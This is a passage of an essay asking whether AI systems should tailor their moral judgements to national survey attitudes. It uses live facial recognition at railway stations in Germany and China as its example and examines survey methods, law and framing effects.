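# Should AI Systems Adapt Their Values to National Public Attitudes? Surveillance, Surveys and the Limits of Local Preference

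## The proposal and the steps it depends on

National adaptation is the proposal that an AI system's value judgements should differ from country to country, following the attitudes that surveys find in each. People in different countries disagree about how closely a government may watch its citizens, whether the police may use facial recognition on crowds, and whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. Yet a few companies train the language models that people in most of these countries use, and a model that gives everyone the same moral advice will conflict with many users' views. *Culture in the Code* (2026), a paper that applies anthropology to AI, objects that the "human" values in these models are often Western values, a problem for which national adaptation is one possible remedy.

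### A station in two countries

Suppose a railway operator asks an AI system to plan live facial recognition for a large station in Germany, then makes the same request for one in China. Cameras would scan every face in the concourse, and software would compare each face within seconds against a list of wanted or missing people. Surveys report more acceptance of the technology in China than in Germany (67 percent against 38 percent in Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?*). Should the two plans differ, and if so, how?

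The case is invented, but it closely resembles real events in Germany. In 2017 the German interior ministry, two federal police agencies and the rail company Deutsche Bahn set up a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, which Rail UK described as a six-month project using the station's existing cameras. DW reported that some 300 volunteers provided photographs and carried transponders so that the organisers could check the software's identifications against the volunteers' actual movements. Privacy advocates objected strongly. In 2026 the German parliament gave the federal police the power to use live facial recognition at stations in special situations of danger. The usual example in the debate was a search for a kidnapped child. The bill needed 316 votes in the Bundestag and got 322, with 134 against and 118 abstentions, according to Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*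 (2026). *Reform des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (Amjahid, 2026) notes that the law has applied since the end of October.

A photograph in The Star's *China tightens security management over facial recognition* (2025) shows passengers at Shijiazhuang station in China checking in by face. This is less intrusive than the system in the example, because the gate compares one face with one stored record to confirm a traveller's identity. Live recognition checks everyone who walks past, including people who never agreed to take part, against a whole list. Chinese and European rules treat the two uses differently, but a survey question about "facial recognition" may not make that distinction.

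### What the system does, and what may differ

The AI system could have any of four jobs in this project. It could inform the operator about how the technology works, how often it errs and what the law requires. It could advise for or against the installation. It could help build the system, by marking camera positions on a floor plan or writing the matching software. Or it could operate the finished system, sending alerts to guards who then stop people.

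All of these require moral judgement, but to very different degrees. Informing needs the least, though the system still has to choose which risks to mention. The interior minister put false identifications at Südkreuz below 1 percent. If that is a share of the people scanned, a rate of half a percent would mean 500 people wrongly flagged each day at a station with 100,000 daily passengers. An operator in either country should be told that number. Operating the cameras needs the most judgement, because the system acts on passengers directly and they have no chance to object first.

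The German and Chinese plans could differ in language and manners, and nobody objects to that. They could also reflect different facts, such as each station's layout, crime and existing cameras. Public opinion is another such fact. A system that warns the German operator to expect protests is reporting an attitude and predicting its effects, which it can do without sharing the attitude or treating it as correct.

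Law varies as well, and by more than the survey figures might lead one to expect. The EU's AI Act bans live facial recognition for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out:

- the search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- the prevention of a terrorist attack or of an imminent threat to life
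- the search for suspects in certain serious crimes

Each member state must pass its own law before its police can rely on an exception. A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, except in emergencies, when the police must request approval within 24 hours. Two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If the railway runs the cameras on behalf of the police, the ban and its exceptions apply. If it acts for itself, it falls under the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems instead, and data-protection law is still a serious obstacle. In a case connected to the face-search company Clearview AI, the Dutch authority rejected the fight against crime as a lawful basis for processing biometric data.

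The Chinese plan must comply with the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which require facial recognition equipment in a public space to be necessary for public security and marked with clear signs. The operator must assess the effect on personal information in advance and keep the assessment for at least three years. Once it stores the faces of 100,000 people, it must file with the provincial authorities within 30 business days. These rules alone would lead a competent planner to write two different plans, even without any survey of public attitudes.

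A country's laws can also conflict with its public's measured attitudes. Germans were the most sceptical of the four publics in the survey behind the 38 percent figure, yet their parliament has authorised facial recognition at stations. The two may be consistent, since people who dislike the technology in general may still want it used to find a kidnapped child. But "follow the country" is ambiguous, because a system that followed German law would help the police within the limits of the statute, while one that followed the survey might be slow to help. Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Einer Demokratie unwürdig* ("unworthy of a democracy"), would want stronger resistance. He argues that a network which scans every face puts the whole population under suspicion, whatever the Bundestag has voted.

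The dispute is about moral judgement, not language, facts or law. Suppose the law permits the system and the operator asks whether installing it would be right. Under national adaptation, the answer could be yes for a station in China and no for an identical one in Germany, only because public opinion differs.

### Alignment, values and two kinds of relativism

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, define alignment as the process of training models to behave according to human preferences and values. In the most common method, people pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the main model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. "Cultural alignment" is a broader idea than national adaptation. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, use the term for a system's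 ability to reflect the values, opinions and knowledge of a culture, so a model that knows the local holidays is already culturally aligned to a small degree.

A preference is a leaning towards one option over another, while a value is a standard by which someone judges options, including their own preferences. A commuter may prefer the facial recognition gate because the queue is shorter, yet object on principle to the railway keeping a record of faces. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that training by comparison does not separate the two, because people express both deep moral commitments and passing tastes by clicking on the better answer. Surveys can have the same problem. A respondent who "accepts" facial recognition may endorse it, enjoy its convenience, or be resigned to it.

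Descriptive relativism is the factual claim that moral beliefs differ between groups, which survey data can support or count against. Moral relativism makes the much stronger claim that what is *right* depends on a group's standards, so no standard is correct for everyone. On this view, the station's cameras could be right in China and wrong in Germany, much as driving on the left is correct in Britain and wrong in France. Universalism, by contrast, holds that some moral standards apply to everyone, regardless of local opinion.

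People often infer moral relativism from descriptive relativism without noticing, but this inference is mistaken. A universalist can accept that countries once disagreed about slavery and still hold that some of them were wrong. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a study of how to evaluate AI across cultures, separates the descriptive question from the moral one by classing its comparisons of values as "Is" and leaving "Ought" to other work.

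Universalism is also easy to confuse with the habit of treating one's own values as everyone's. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite an argument by the researcher Varshney that a single model for the whole world amounts to "moral universalism", because it passes off its developers' values as universal. That is a fair charge against developers. It isn't an objection to universalism in the philosophical sense, since someone who thinks that some standards hold everywhere can think that a company in California has picked the wrong ones. Nor must a universalist want one answer to every question. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes building AI to support human flourishing, rejects both a single moral doctrine and absolute relativism. It suggests anchoring systems to values that recur across many cultures, such as bodily safety and the ability to exercise agency. (Strictly speaking, that a value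 recurs is one more descriptive fact. A universalist would want some further reason to think it binding.)

### The argument in four steps

With these terms, the case for national adaptation comes out as follows:

1. **Measurement.** Surveys measure a public's real attitude to a practice such as live facial recognition.
2. **Comparison.** Answers from different countries mean the same thing, and an average fairly represents each country.
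3. **Authority.** What a public accepts settles what is right there, or at least what is legitimate.
4. **Implementation.** Developers can make a model follow the result.

Few advocates write down all four steps. Much of the technical work assumes the first two and concentrates on implementation. Some proposals are milder. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) argues for adapting models to cultural communities, but treats data about a community as a starting guess. The system should revise that guess as it learns about the person using it, and should never let it override that person's own stated values. This seems sensible for a chatbot helping someone plan a wedding. It helps much less at the station, where the user is the railway and the passengers on camera can't correct the guess because the system never hears from them.

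The measurement step fails if survey answers don't reflect what people think. Answers may depend on the wording of the question, ignorance of how the technology works, or what is safe to tell a stranger. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, the journal article on the four-country survey, raise the possibility that citizens of authoritarian states know less about the risks or feel powerless to oppose them. They also cite a study of 6,100 Chinese citizens in which 75 percent wanted the option of traditional identification instead of facial recognition. That result is hard to reconcile with a high acceptance rate, unless "accept" is meant in a weak sense.

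Survey answers can be hard to compare even when every respondent is candid. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's analysis of 1,500 people from 75 countries, the most common request, made by 49 percent, was for AI to be truthful. But some of them meant that it should cite sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted it to voice unpopular views. People who call a technology "acceptable" may well differ as much in what they mean. Averages can also hide disagreement within a country. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) observes that even a single community may lack a consensus, and the groups that disagree may also differ in how much the technology harms them. Kostka and colleagues cite an American survey in which about 60 percent of white respondents trusted the police with facial recognition, compared with 43 percent of Black respondents, and they note that the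 software's misidentifications fall especially on minorities and women. A national average would therefore give the most weight to the people at least risk from the technology.

The authority step is the philosophical one, and it fails if passengers have claims that a majority cannot give up on their behalf. One could defend the step with moral relativism, or with the universalist view that people everywhere have a right to govern themselves, so a public's acceptance makes a practice legitimate even where it is unwise. The universalist defence doesn't obviously support using surveys, because self-government normally works through elections, parliaments and courts. The 322 members who voted for the German police law have a kind of authority that a sample of internet users lacks.

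Implementation fails if a model cannot keep to the attitudes its developers give it. Bravansky and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer 72 two-option survey questions as a person from a given country would, and scored how closely its answers matched those of real respondents. For China, the score was 0.60 when the model just picked an option and 0.68 when it reasoned first. The error ranges overlap slightly, so I wouldn't rely on that difference.

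The larger problem was in open-ended tasks, such as writing an editorial or a social media post, where 40 percent of the answers for China took no position that the researchers could classify. Newer models may do better, but a station operator's request looks more like those tasks than like a questionnaire.

### Why success at one step doesn't carry over

A perfect survey of Chinese rail passengers, in which everyone understood the technology and answered without fear, might find that 80 percent accept live facial recognition at their station. The other 20 percent would still pass under the same cameras, and the survey would not establish whether the majority's acceptance justifies scanning them. A figure of 95 percent would mean fewer objectors but would leave that question open.

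A terrible survey, with leading questions and frightened respondents, gives no reason to doubt that public acceptance determines what is right. A moral relativist can discard the data and keep the theory, though they no longer know what is right in that country. Implementation is also a separate question. A model that reproduced Chinese opinion flawlessly would be an engineering success, but that would not settle whether anyone should deploy it.

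Since the argument needs all four steps, modest doubts add up. Someone who is 80 percent confident of each step, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41 percent confident that all four hold (0.8⁴). Better questionnaires can fix measurement errors, and better training may fix a model that doesn't follow instructions, but neither can show that a majority may decide for the people who object. A flaw in this argument doesn't prove that the two station plans should contain the same moral advice, because a developer might have another reason to defer to local opinion, such as distrust of its own judgement about a country it barely knows.

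## What surveys find about tolerance of surveillance

Tolerance of surveillance is the share of people who say they accept a given form of monitoring, and it depends on the question asked. Researchers have asked people what their government should have the right to do, whether they accept facial recognition "in general", and whether the police may scan a crowd from a van to find a suspect. The answers differ a great deal, and countries don't always rank in the same order. A developer who wanted the two station plans to follow public attitudes would first have to choose which question to measure them by.

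### Three questions in the World Values Survey

The broadest evidence comes from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values in dozens of countries. *Attitudes Towards Science, Technology, and Surveillance in 49 Countries* (2021), a short analysis of the survey's seventh wave, covers interviews with more than 70,000 people between 2017 and 2021, though the number of countries varies slightly between analyses. Researchers select participants at random, and each adult has a known chance of selection, so about a thousand interviews can represent a whole country, including people who never go online.

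The interviewers asked whether the government of the respondent's country should have the right to do three things:

- watch public places with video cameras
- monitor e-mails and everything else that people send each other online
- gather information on any resident of the country without telling them

Respondents choose one of four answers, which the World Values Survey (2023) codebook lists as "definitely should have the right", "probably should", "probably should not" and "definitely should not". There is no neutral option, though interviewers record "don't know" separately.

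None of the three items mentions a purpose, a court order, a limit on how long the state may keep the data, or facial recognition. They also concern what a government should have the right to do, and someone can support that right while hoping the government rarely uses it.

The results depend heavily on which answers one counts. In the Cypriot data file, 110 of 1,000 people said that the government definitely should have the right to video surveillance, and another 206 said that it probably should. Tolerance is therefore 11 percent if only a firm yes counts and about 32 percent if a hesitant yes counts too. (These are raw counts, so they illustrate the arithmetic and don't estimate Cypriot opinion.)

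Kostka and colleagues report only the share of respondents who gave a firm yes to video surveillance in the four countries they studied: 43 percent in China, 35 percent in the UK, 26 percent in Germany and 23 percent in the US. Fewer than half of the Chinese respondents gave that answer, and the British were closer to the Chinese than to the Americans, which doesn't fit the common picture of a tolerant China and a uniformly sceptical West. Tolerance also doesn't follow the number of cameras. By the counts that Kostka and colleagues cite, the US had 15.3 surveillance cameras per 100 people and China 14.4, about twice the British or German rate, yet a firm yes was most common in China and least common in the US.

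Across the 51 countries in the wave, about 36 percent of respondents said that their government definitely or probably should have the right to monitor e-mail. That average combines the two favourable answers, so it can't be compared with the 43 percent for cameras in China.

One might expect support for surveillance to be highest in repressive countries with fast-growing economies. *Attitudes Towards Science, Technology, and Surveillance in 49 Countries* tests this by combining the three items into an index and comparing national averages. Both links turn out to be weak. Economic growth accounts for 15 percent of the variation between countries in a straight-line fit (an R-squared of 0.15), and the level of democracy for 10 percent (an R-squared of 0.10), with democracies somewhat less supportive. In terms of correlation, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect line and 0 no linear link at all,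 that is roughly 0.39 for growth and −0.32 for democracy. So a developer can't work out a public's attitude from its form of government, and has to measure it. (The weak link with democracy might also mean that few people in repressive countries feigned support, as the analysis suggests, although fear could equally have hidden a real difference in the other direction.)

National averages also reveal little about individuals. In the United States, for example, rich states vote Democratic while rich people vote Republican. *Comparing public support for digital surveillance policies in 50 countries* (Jin, Guo and Lu, 2024) addresses this problem with a multi-level analysis, which estimates the influence of personal and national characteristics together. It uses data from 75,721 respondents in 50 countries or regions to compare cultural, institutional and informational explanations for people's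 support for digital surveillance.

Cultural factors had consistent effects on attitudes to both cameras and internet monitoring, regardless of how much people trusted politics. The effects of institutions depended on political trust, while those of information differed between cameras and the internet. The cultural result supports national adaptation, because it suggests that the differences between countries have some fairly stable basis. The other two results count against giving each country a single "surveillance score", since a public's view of cameras is a poor guide to its view of e-mail monitoring.

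### Facial recognition in four countries

The survey by Kostka and colleagues that produced the 38 and 67 percent figures is the most direct comparison of Germany and China on facial recognition. Its method differs a lot from that of the WVS. In August and September 2019, a Berlin survey firm recruited people through more than 100 apps and mobile websites for purposes such as shopping, photo-sharing and messaging. Users could earn a small reward, such as a voucher or premium content, by filling in a questionnaire, and they didn't know its topic when they opted in. About 70 percent completed it. The firm removed questionnaires with suspiciously quick or repetitive answers, leaving 6,633 people.

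The firm used a quota sample, recruiting set numbers of people by age (18 to 65), gender and region, then weighted the answers to correct small remaining imbalances. A quota makes the sample resemble the population in those respects but not necessarily in others. A 40-year-old from Munich who fills in questionnaires on a phone for PayPal credit may well be keener on technology than a neighbour of the same age who would never do so. Kostka and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They give margins of error of about 2.5 percentage points, but these cover only chance variation, not bias from the kind of person who signs up.

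The researchers also excluded the 535 people, 8.1 percent of the total, who had never heard of facial recognition. The remaining 6,099 were working-age internet users who had heard of the technology, a narrower group than the passengers at a station.

The main question was "In general, do you accept or oppose the use of facial recognition technology?" Respondents had five options, from strong opposition to strong acceptance, with a neutral one in the middle. In China, 67 percent accepted the technology, 25 percent were neutral and 9 percent opposed it. Acceptance was 50 percent in the UK and 48 percent in the US. Germany was the most sceptical of the four countries, but even there more people accepted the technology (38 percent) than opposed it (31 percent), and the other 31 percent were neutral. (An article from Freie Universität Berlin about the study puts German opposition at just under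 22 percent, which is the British figure in the journal article.)

Acceptance also varied within countries. It was 70 percent in eastern China and 63 percent in the less developed west. In Germany it was 40 percent in the formerly communist east and 37 percent in the west, but only 172 respondents were from the east, so that gap could easily be due to chance. Strong opposition differed more, at 15 percent in the west and 9 percent in the east, despite the east's history of surveillance by the secret police. Kostka's explanation is that many easterners hope the technology will bring social order and stability.

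Respondents may also have been thinking of very different things when they answered. They had most often seen facial recognition on smartphones, which 57 percent mentioned overall and more than 78 percent in China. Unlocking one's own phone has little in common with police scanning faces in a station. A fifth of the Germans reported having seen facial recognition in streets and railway stations, but most of them had presumably seen ordinary cameras, since Südkreuz was the only German station that had tried it at the time, as far as Kostka and colleagues knew.

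### How the ranking changes with the question

Kostka and colleagues also asked about particular uses of facial recognition and about who should run it. The table gives the percentage of respondents who accepted it in each case.

| What respondents accepted | China | Germany | UK | US | Order, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in general | 67 | 38 | 50 | 48 | China, UK, US, Germany |
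| Private use | 71 | 33 | 50 | 52 | China, US, UK, Germany |
| Government use | 51 | 38 | 42 | 37 | China, UK, Germany, US |
| Run by the central government | 60 | 37 | 47 | 35 | China, UK, Germany, US |
| Run by private firms | 17 | 15 | 20 | 30 | US, UK, China, Germany |
| Run by public-private partnerships | 53 | 58 | 51 | 48 | Germany, China, UK, US |

These numbers come from the article's results section. The discussion section gives a few of them incorrectly, for instance putting British acceptance of private use at 30 percent.

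Germany ranks last on the general question but first on public-private partnerships. China ranks first on the general question but third, just ahead of Germany, when a private firm is in charge. Some differences in the ranking are too small to be meaningful, such as Germany's 38 percent and America's 37 percent for government use. But sampling error can't explain how much the gap between China and Germany changes. China leads Germany by 29 points on the general question, 13 points for government use and 2 points for private firms, while Germany leads China for partnerships.

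The trial at Südkreuz station involved a ministry, the federal police and a rail company, so an operator could describe a similar project in more than one way. The German acceptance rate is 15 percent for a project run by a private firm, 37 percent for one run by the central government and 58 percent for a partnership, which is higher than the Chinese figure. A model that followed national attitudes could therefore be more or less cautious in Germany than in China, depending on how the operator described the same cameras.

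The respondents may not have thought hard about these distinctions. Kostka and colleagues point out that almost all state surveillance technology involves a private company, so a firm preference between "government" and "partnership" suggests limited knowledge of how such systems come about. That is a reason to be wary of the partnership figures in particular.

The countries' ranking is reasonably stable, though, when the question is about the state. Both rows about government in the table give the order China, UK, Germany, US. So do another question in the survey, on whether people generally support surveillance by their government (52, 47, 40 and 38 percent), and the WVS figures for a firm yes to video surveillance, which come from a different and better kind of sample. The ranking changes when the question involves private companies or people's own devices. The general question mixes these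 with government surveillance, which probably explains why Americans rank above Germans on it, since they are much more relaxed about private use (52 against 33 percent) and no more relaxed about the government.

For a station where the police do the searching, the figures for government use are a better guide than the well-known 67 and 38 percent. China's figure is still the higher one, but at 51 percent it is only a bare majority.

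### What goes with acceptance

Kostka and colleagues used a regression to find which beliefs and characteristics go with acceptance when others are held equal. In every country, people who expected privacy violations or discrimination were less accepting, and people who thought facial recognition more reliable than other ways of identifying someone had around twice the odds of accepting it. Germans who expected better security had about three times the odds. Convenience was strongly associated with greater acceptance in three countries but had no association with it in Germany, which fits the idea that Germans judge the technology by different standards.

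The researchers were puzzled that people in China who expected the technology to increase surveillance were less likely to accept it, while people in Germany who expected this were more likely to. These Germans may want more surveillance, like the easterners who hope for order, but the data can't confirm that. The Chinese result counts against reading the 67 percent as evidence that Chinese people accept surveillance.

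The article concludes that people think first of convenience and security, rather than surveillance and control. This seems a little strong, because a majority of respondents named increased surveillance as a consequence of the technology. A safer conclusion is that many people expect more surveillance and accept the technology anyway.

*Under big brother's watchful eye*, a later study by the same team (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2023), combined an online survey in the four countries with interviews to examine official use in public places. Approval was highest in China and lowest in Germany and the US, with the UK in the middle, the same order as the government rows in the table. People were more accepting if they trusted government institutions, liked technology or thought that the central government should manage it. Awareness of their country's history of surveillance also shaped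 their views. Concern about privacy had the largest influence in all four countries. Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society's acceptance of biometric surveillance* adds that fear of terrorism was a bigger factor in the US than in some of the other countries.

If trust in government explains much of the difference, the surveys may be measuring opinions of particular governments more than deep values about privacy. Someone who accepts cameras because the current authorities seem competent hasn't endorsed the same cameras under their successors. An election or a scandal could therefore make a country's survey results out of date.

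Kostka (2023), in *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts*, combined surveys on facial recognition, contact-tracing apps and China's social credit systems, which reward and punish conduct through "redlists" and blacklists. She uses "digital doubters" to describe people who clearly disapprove of such government-led technologies, a group that high approval rates tend to hide. Doubters were up to 10 percent of respondents in China, about 20 percent in the UK and the US, and 30 percent in Germany. Even 5 percent of China's population would be tens of millions of people. The less people trusted their government, the more likely they were to be doubters. Many worried about privacy, but the strongest opponents were mainly unconvinced that the technologies did any good, a practical objection that better evidence might answer.

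Kostka also cites a classification of Americans by the privacy researcher Alan Westin. In surveys he described in 1996, 25 percent were "privacy fundamentalists", who wanted to protect privacy at almost any cost, 18 percent were unconcerned, and 57 percent were "pragmatists", who weighed the risks and benefits of each case. The numbers are thirty years old, but a large group of pragmatists would help to explain the table. Pragmatists have no fixed level of tolerance for a survey to measure, because their answer depends on what they would get in return and who would hold the data.

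### Chinese opinion beyond the 67 percent

A second Chinese survey, from 2019, gives a rather different impression. The Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center, a think tank affiliated with the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*, surveyed 6,152 people in October and November about facial recognition in transport hubs, schools, residential complexes and shopping malls. According to Sixth Tone's *User Concerns Over Facial Recognition High, China Survey Says*, 80 percent worried that their personal information would leak because of poor security. About 74 percent would have preferred an alternative to giving their facial data, and 83 percent wanted a way to see or delete it. Yet 60 to 70 percent also agreed that the technology was convenient and made them safer.

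Kostka and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people want to keep traditional identification. Its results are compatible with theirs, since a person can like the fast gate at the station and still want a staffed one next to it. But Nandu's question is more relevant to live recognition, because a system that scans everyone in the concourse offers no alternative. A developer who relied on the 67 percent would conclude that the Chinese public is comfortable with the plan, without learning from Nandu's results that it lacks the alternative most people want.

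People in China have acted on such concerns. In the same autumn, a law professor in Zhejiang province sued a safari park that had made face scans compulsory for visitors, arguing that the park was collecting data it didn't need. Kostka describes how the Suzhou city government introduced a "civility code" as part of its social credit system and had to drop it within days because of protests. Neither case shows how many people agreed with the objectors, but both are hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese citizens don't mind.

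When asked about the high Chinese figures, Kostka told Freie Universität Berlin that "resignation may be a part of it", because many people feel helpless against government surveillance. If she is right, some of the 67 percent answered as they did because they believe they cannot prevent it.

The largest attempt to gather Chinese residents' views on surveillance came from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra. *Surveillance, privacy and agency*, by its analysts Daria Impiombato, Yvonne Lau and Luisa Gyhn, describes the project, as Democracy Digest reported. Over four months, more than 55,000 people in China gave their opinions of surveillance technologies on an interactive website, over thirty times the number of Chinese respondents in the four-country survey.

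Even with 55,000 participants, the project's sample is not representative, because people who choose to use a foreign-run website about surveillance are an unusual group. The institute itself warned that China's population and regional differences make general conclusions difficult, and that participants may not have answered truthfully on a subject where dissent carries risks. Surveillance is far more intense in Xinjiang than elsewhere, for instance, so a single "Chinese attitude" would average over people with very different experiences of it. The project is better at showing which concerns people have than how common those concerns are.

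### Polls on police facial recognition

National polls can go into more detail than international ones. Two from 2019, now mainly of historical interest, asked Americans about facial recognition. The Pew Research Center surveyed 4,272 adults and found that 56 percent trusted law enforcement to use it responsibly, compared with 36 percent for technology companies and 18 percent for advertisers. Kostka and colleagues, who summarise the Pew poll, found that only 37 percent accepted government use. Trusting the police to use the technology responsibly is different from accepting its use by the government, and "the police" may also sound better to Americans than "the government".

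*Beyond face value* (2019), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, used a YouGov survey of 4,109 UK adults about facial recognition. With appropriate safeguards, 70 percent would allow the police to use it in criminal investigations, but 61 percent were uncomfortable with its use on public transport. Forty-six percent wanted the public to be able to consent or opt out, rising to 56 percent among ethnic minorities. Only 53 percent said they knew anything about the technology.

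The best recent data also come from Britain, where the government is expanding live facial recognition. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a January 2025 survey of a random sample of 3,920 people in England and Wales. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, is hardly neutral on this issue, but its sampling was much better than that of most polls on the subject. Police use of facial recognition was supported by 64 percent of respondents and opposed by 11 percent, but only 14 percent supported it strongly.

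The survey then described a van that scans passers-by and compares them with a police list of suspects, much like the station system. Twenty-four percent thought this was always acceptable, 35 percent usually, 29 percent sometimes and 8 percent never. One can therefore accurately report either that 88 percent of the public finds live facial recognition acceptable or that only 24 percent accepts it without conditions.

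Acceptance of live recognition depends a lot on where it is used. Asked to tick the places where it would be acceptable, 81 percent of respondents chose airports and 70 percent chose train and bus stations, but only 37 percent chose residential streets. The local crime rate made a similar difference. In areas with a lot of crime, 45 percent thought live recognition always acceptable, against 14 percent in areas with little. The question formats differ too much for an exact comparison, but the 44-point gap between airports and residential streets in one country is larger than the 29-point gap between China and Germany on the general question. A camera's location may therefore be a better predictor of whether someone will accept it than the country they live in.

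Even people who gave the firmest answers often made exceptions. Of the 306 people who had said that the police should never use live recognition to find suspects, 54 percent accepted it for murder when they saw a list of offences, and only 30 percent rejected it for every crime. German sceptics may be just as willing to make exceptions.

Support varied most with trust in the police. It was 81 percent among people who trusted the police completely and 30 percent among those who didn't trust them at all. Black respondents, people under 35 and people with degrees were more likely to oppose the technology. Of all respondents, 4 percent said they would completely avoid an area with live recognition, and another 17 percent said they would consider avoiding it or spend less time there. Ethnic minority respondents were more likely to give either answer.

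Later polls have had broadly similar results. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, lists several independent studies whose findings resemble the Home Office's. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports that in February 2026, 64 percent of 970 adults in England and Wales supported the government's plan for 40 more vans with live facial recognition, and 17 percent opposed it. When Ipsos asked about the trade-off with privacy, 53 percent said they would accept some loss of privacy in public if it helped the police to catch more criminals, while 24 percent thought that protecting ordinary people's privacy was more important.

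It is harder to establish whether attitudes are changing, because most pollsters ask new questions each time. The 61 percent who were uncomfortable with facial recognition on public transport in 2019 can't be directly compared with the 70 percent who accepted it at stations in 2025, because only the 2025 question was specifically about the police. Two psychologists, Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray, repeated their questions, as they explain in an article for the University of Reading. In 2020, 79 percent of their British respondents were comfortable with the police using the technology to search for people on watchlists, and in January 2026 almost 80 percent were. Over the same period, trust in the police to use it responsibly fell from 63 percent to around 55 percent, a change that a single measure of "acceptance" would have missed. The first survey covered the whole UK and the second only England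 and Wales, so the fall may be slightly larger or smaller than it looks.

Coverage of a poll for Face Int, a company that sells biometric security, shows how much a headline can depend on the choice of question. In May, *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026) reported that 61 percent of 2,000 British adults feared that errors could wrongly implicate them and that 57 percent saw live facial recognition as a step towards a surveillance state. A month later, *UK poll finds strong support for facial recognition* (Tarre, 2026), which appears to cover the same poll, emphasised 81 percent support for use at borders and 73 percent for use by the police and security forces. If it was the same poll, many of the same people must have given both kinds of answer.

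Two methods of gathering opinion in Scotland produced a similar split. Biometric Update's *Scottish public split over use of live facial recognition by Police Scotland* reports that about 60 percent of respondents to a Police Scotland poll were comfortable with live facial recognition in each of three specific scenarios, but the comments the force invited from the public opposed its use. People who write comments usually feel more strongly than those who answer a pollster. A survey cannot determine which of the two groups a model should follow.

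In Germany, the political decision came before the polling. The Bundestag first approved live recognition for the federal police in July 2026, despite the opposition's alarm, as taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reported. It voted again in September because of what Pforzheimer Zeitung called a mishap in the first vote. In the preceding year, German pollsters had asked about security more broadly. In October 2025, 78 percent of 2,000 adults agreed that security measures should not disproportionately restrict personal freedom, according to Stiftung für Zukunftsfragen's *Chart of the week, 2025-KW42* (2025). This statement is difficult to disagree with, since "disproportionately" already means "too much". In March 2026, pollsters for the digital industry association Bitkom asked about hybrid attacks, which combine cyberattacks with other hostile acts. Bitkom's *Hybride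 Angriffe* (2026) reported public support for giving the security authorities more powers. A person could consistently give both answers and either support or oppose the cameras at Südkreuz.

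## How wording and information change the answers

Mixed poll results are a more serious problem for national adaptation if people's answers about the same system depend on a phrase the pollster happened to add. Researchers test for this by randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question. Because the assignment is random, a large gap between the groups must come from the wording.

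### Framing effects and information effects

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same thing in different words. Suppose a pollster tells half of a sample that the software at the station judges 99.5 percent of passengers correctly, and tells the other half that it misjudges 0.5 percent. Both statements give the same error rate. If most of the first group accept the cameras and most of the second group oppose them, the pollster has learned very little about what people think of them, and could have got either result by choosing the wording.

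An information effect is a change in answers caused by telling respondents a relevant fact they did not have in mind. Suppose the pollster adds that this error rate means 500 people a day would be wrongly flagged at a large station, and acceptance falls. The people who changed their answer may have had a good reason. Their earlier answer was poorly informed but not arbitrary, since it followed from what they knew at the time.

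One can tell a wording effect from an information effect by asking whether a consistent person with ordinary knowledge could have a good reason to answer the two versions differently. The figure of 500 people could give them one, since few passengers would have done the multiplication themselves, but stating the same error rate in another way would not.

Real experiments are often harder to classify. Political scientists use "framing" for any choice of what to emphasise. Many of their experiments on surveillance add a purpose, a threat or an example to the question, which can remind people of a fact, make them give it more weight, or change what they think the question is about.

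### Adding a reason: terrorism and national security

*Will You Accept the Government's Friend Request?* (Siegel, 2013) reports an online survey from October 2008 that asked 883 registered voters in the United States whether they agreed with the government "monitoring internet usage". For a randomly chosen half, the question added that this was done "in an effort to prevent terrorism". That short phrase raised support by more than three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Among people who never used social networks, the estimated average moved from "disagree somewhat" to a little below neutral, so the phrase reduced opposition more than it created support.

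This looks like a framing effect, because the monitoring is the same in both versions. But Siegel suggests the phrase may work partly by reminding people what they know about data-gathering and terrorism, which would make it closer to an information effect. The phrase may also change the kind of monitoring people imagine. Someone who reads only "monitoring internet usage" might picture officials reading political opponents' messages, and could sensibly object to that while accepting a search for terrorists.

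The phrase had less effect on people who spent more time on social networks, and almost none on the heaviest users. Siegel thinks these people had already considered what they were willing to reveal. If so, wording matters less once someone has a considered view. But the evidence is thin, because only 13 respondents reported two or more hours of use a day and the result narrowly passes a one-sided statistical test.

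Antoine (2022), in *The power of a promise*, looked for a similar effect across 29 countries, using 22,443 people's answers from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a survey that uses the same questions in many countries. One question was whether the government should have the right to monitor e-mails and other information exchanged online. Another was about secretly collecting information on anyone in the country, and began with a statement that people disagree about measures taken "in the name of national security". Antoine treated only the second question as including a justification for surveillance.

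With the justification, 33 percent of respondents were more favourable, 47 percent gave the same answer and 20 percent were less favourable. Some of these changes are probably noise, because people asked the same question twice don't always give the same answer. Antoine also found that people who were initially least favourable tended to move furthest towards acceptance. This is partly because someone who has chosen the lowest of four answers can only move up.

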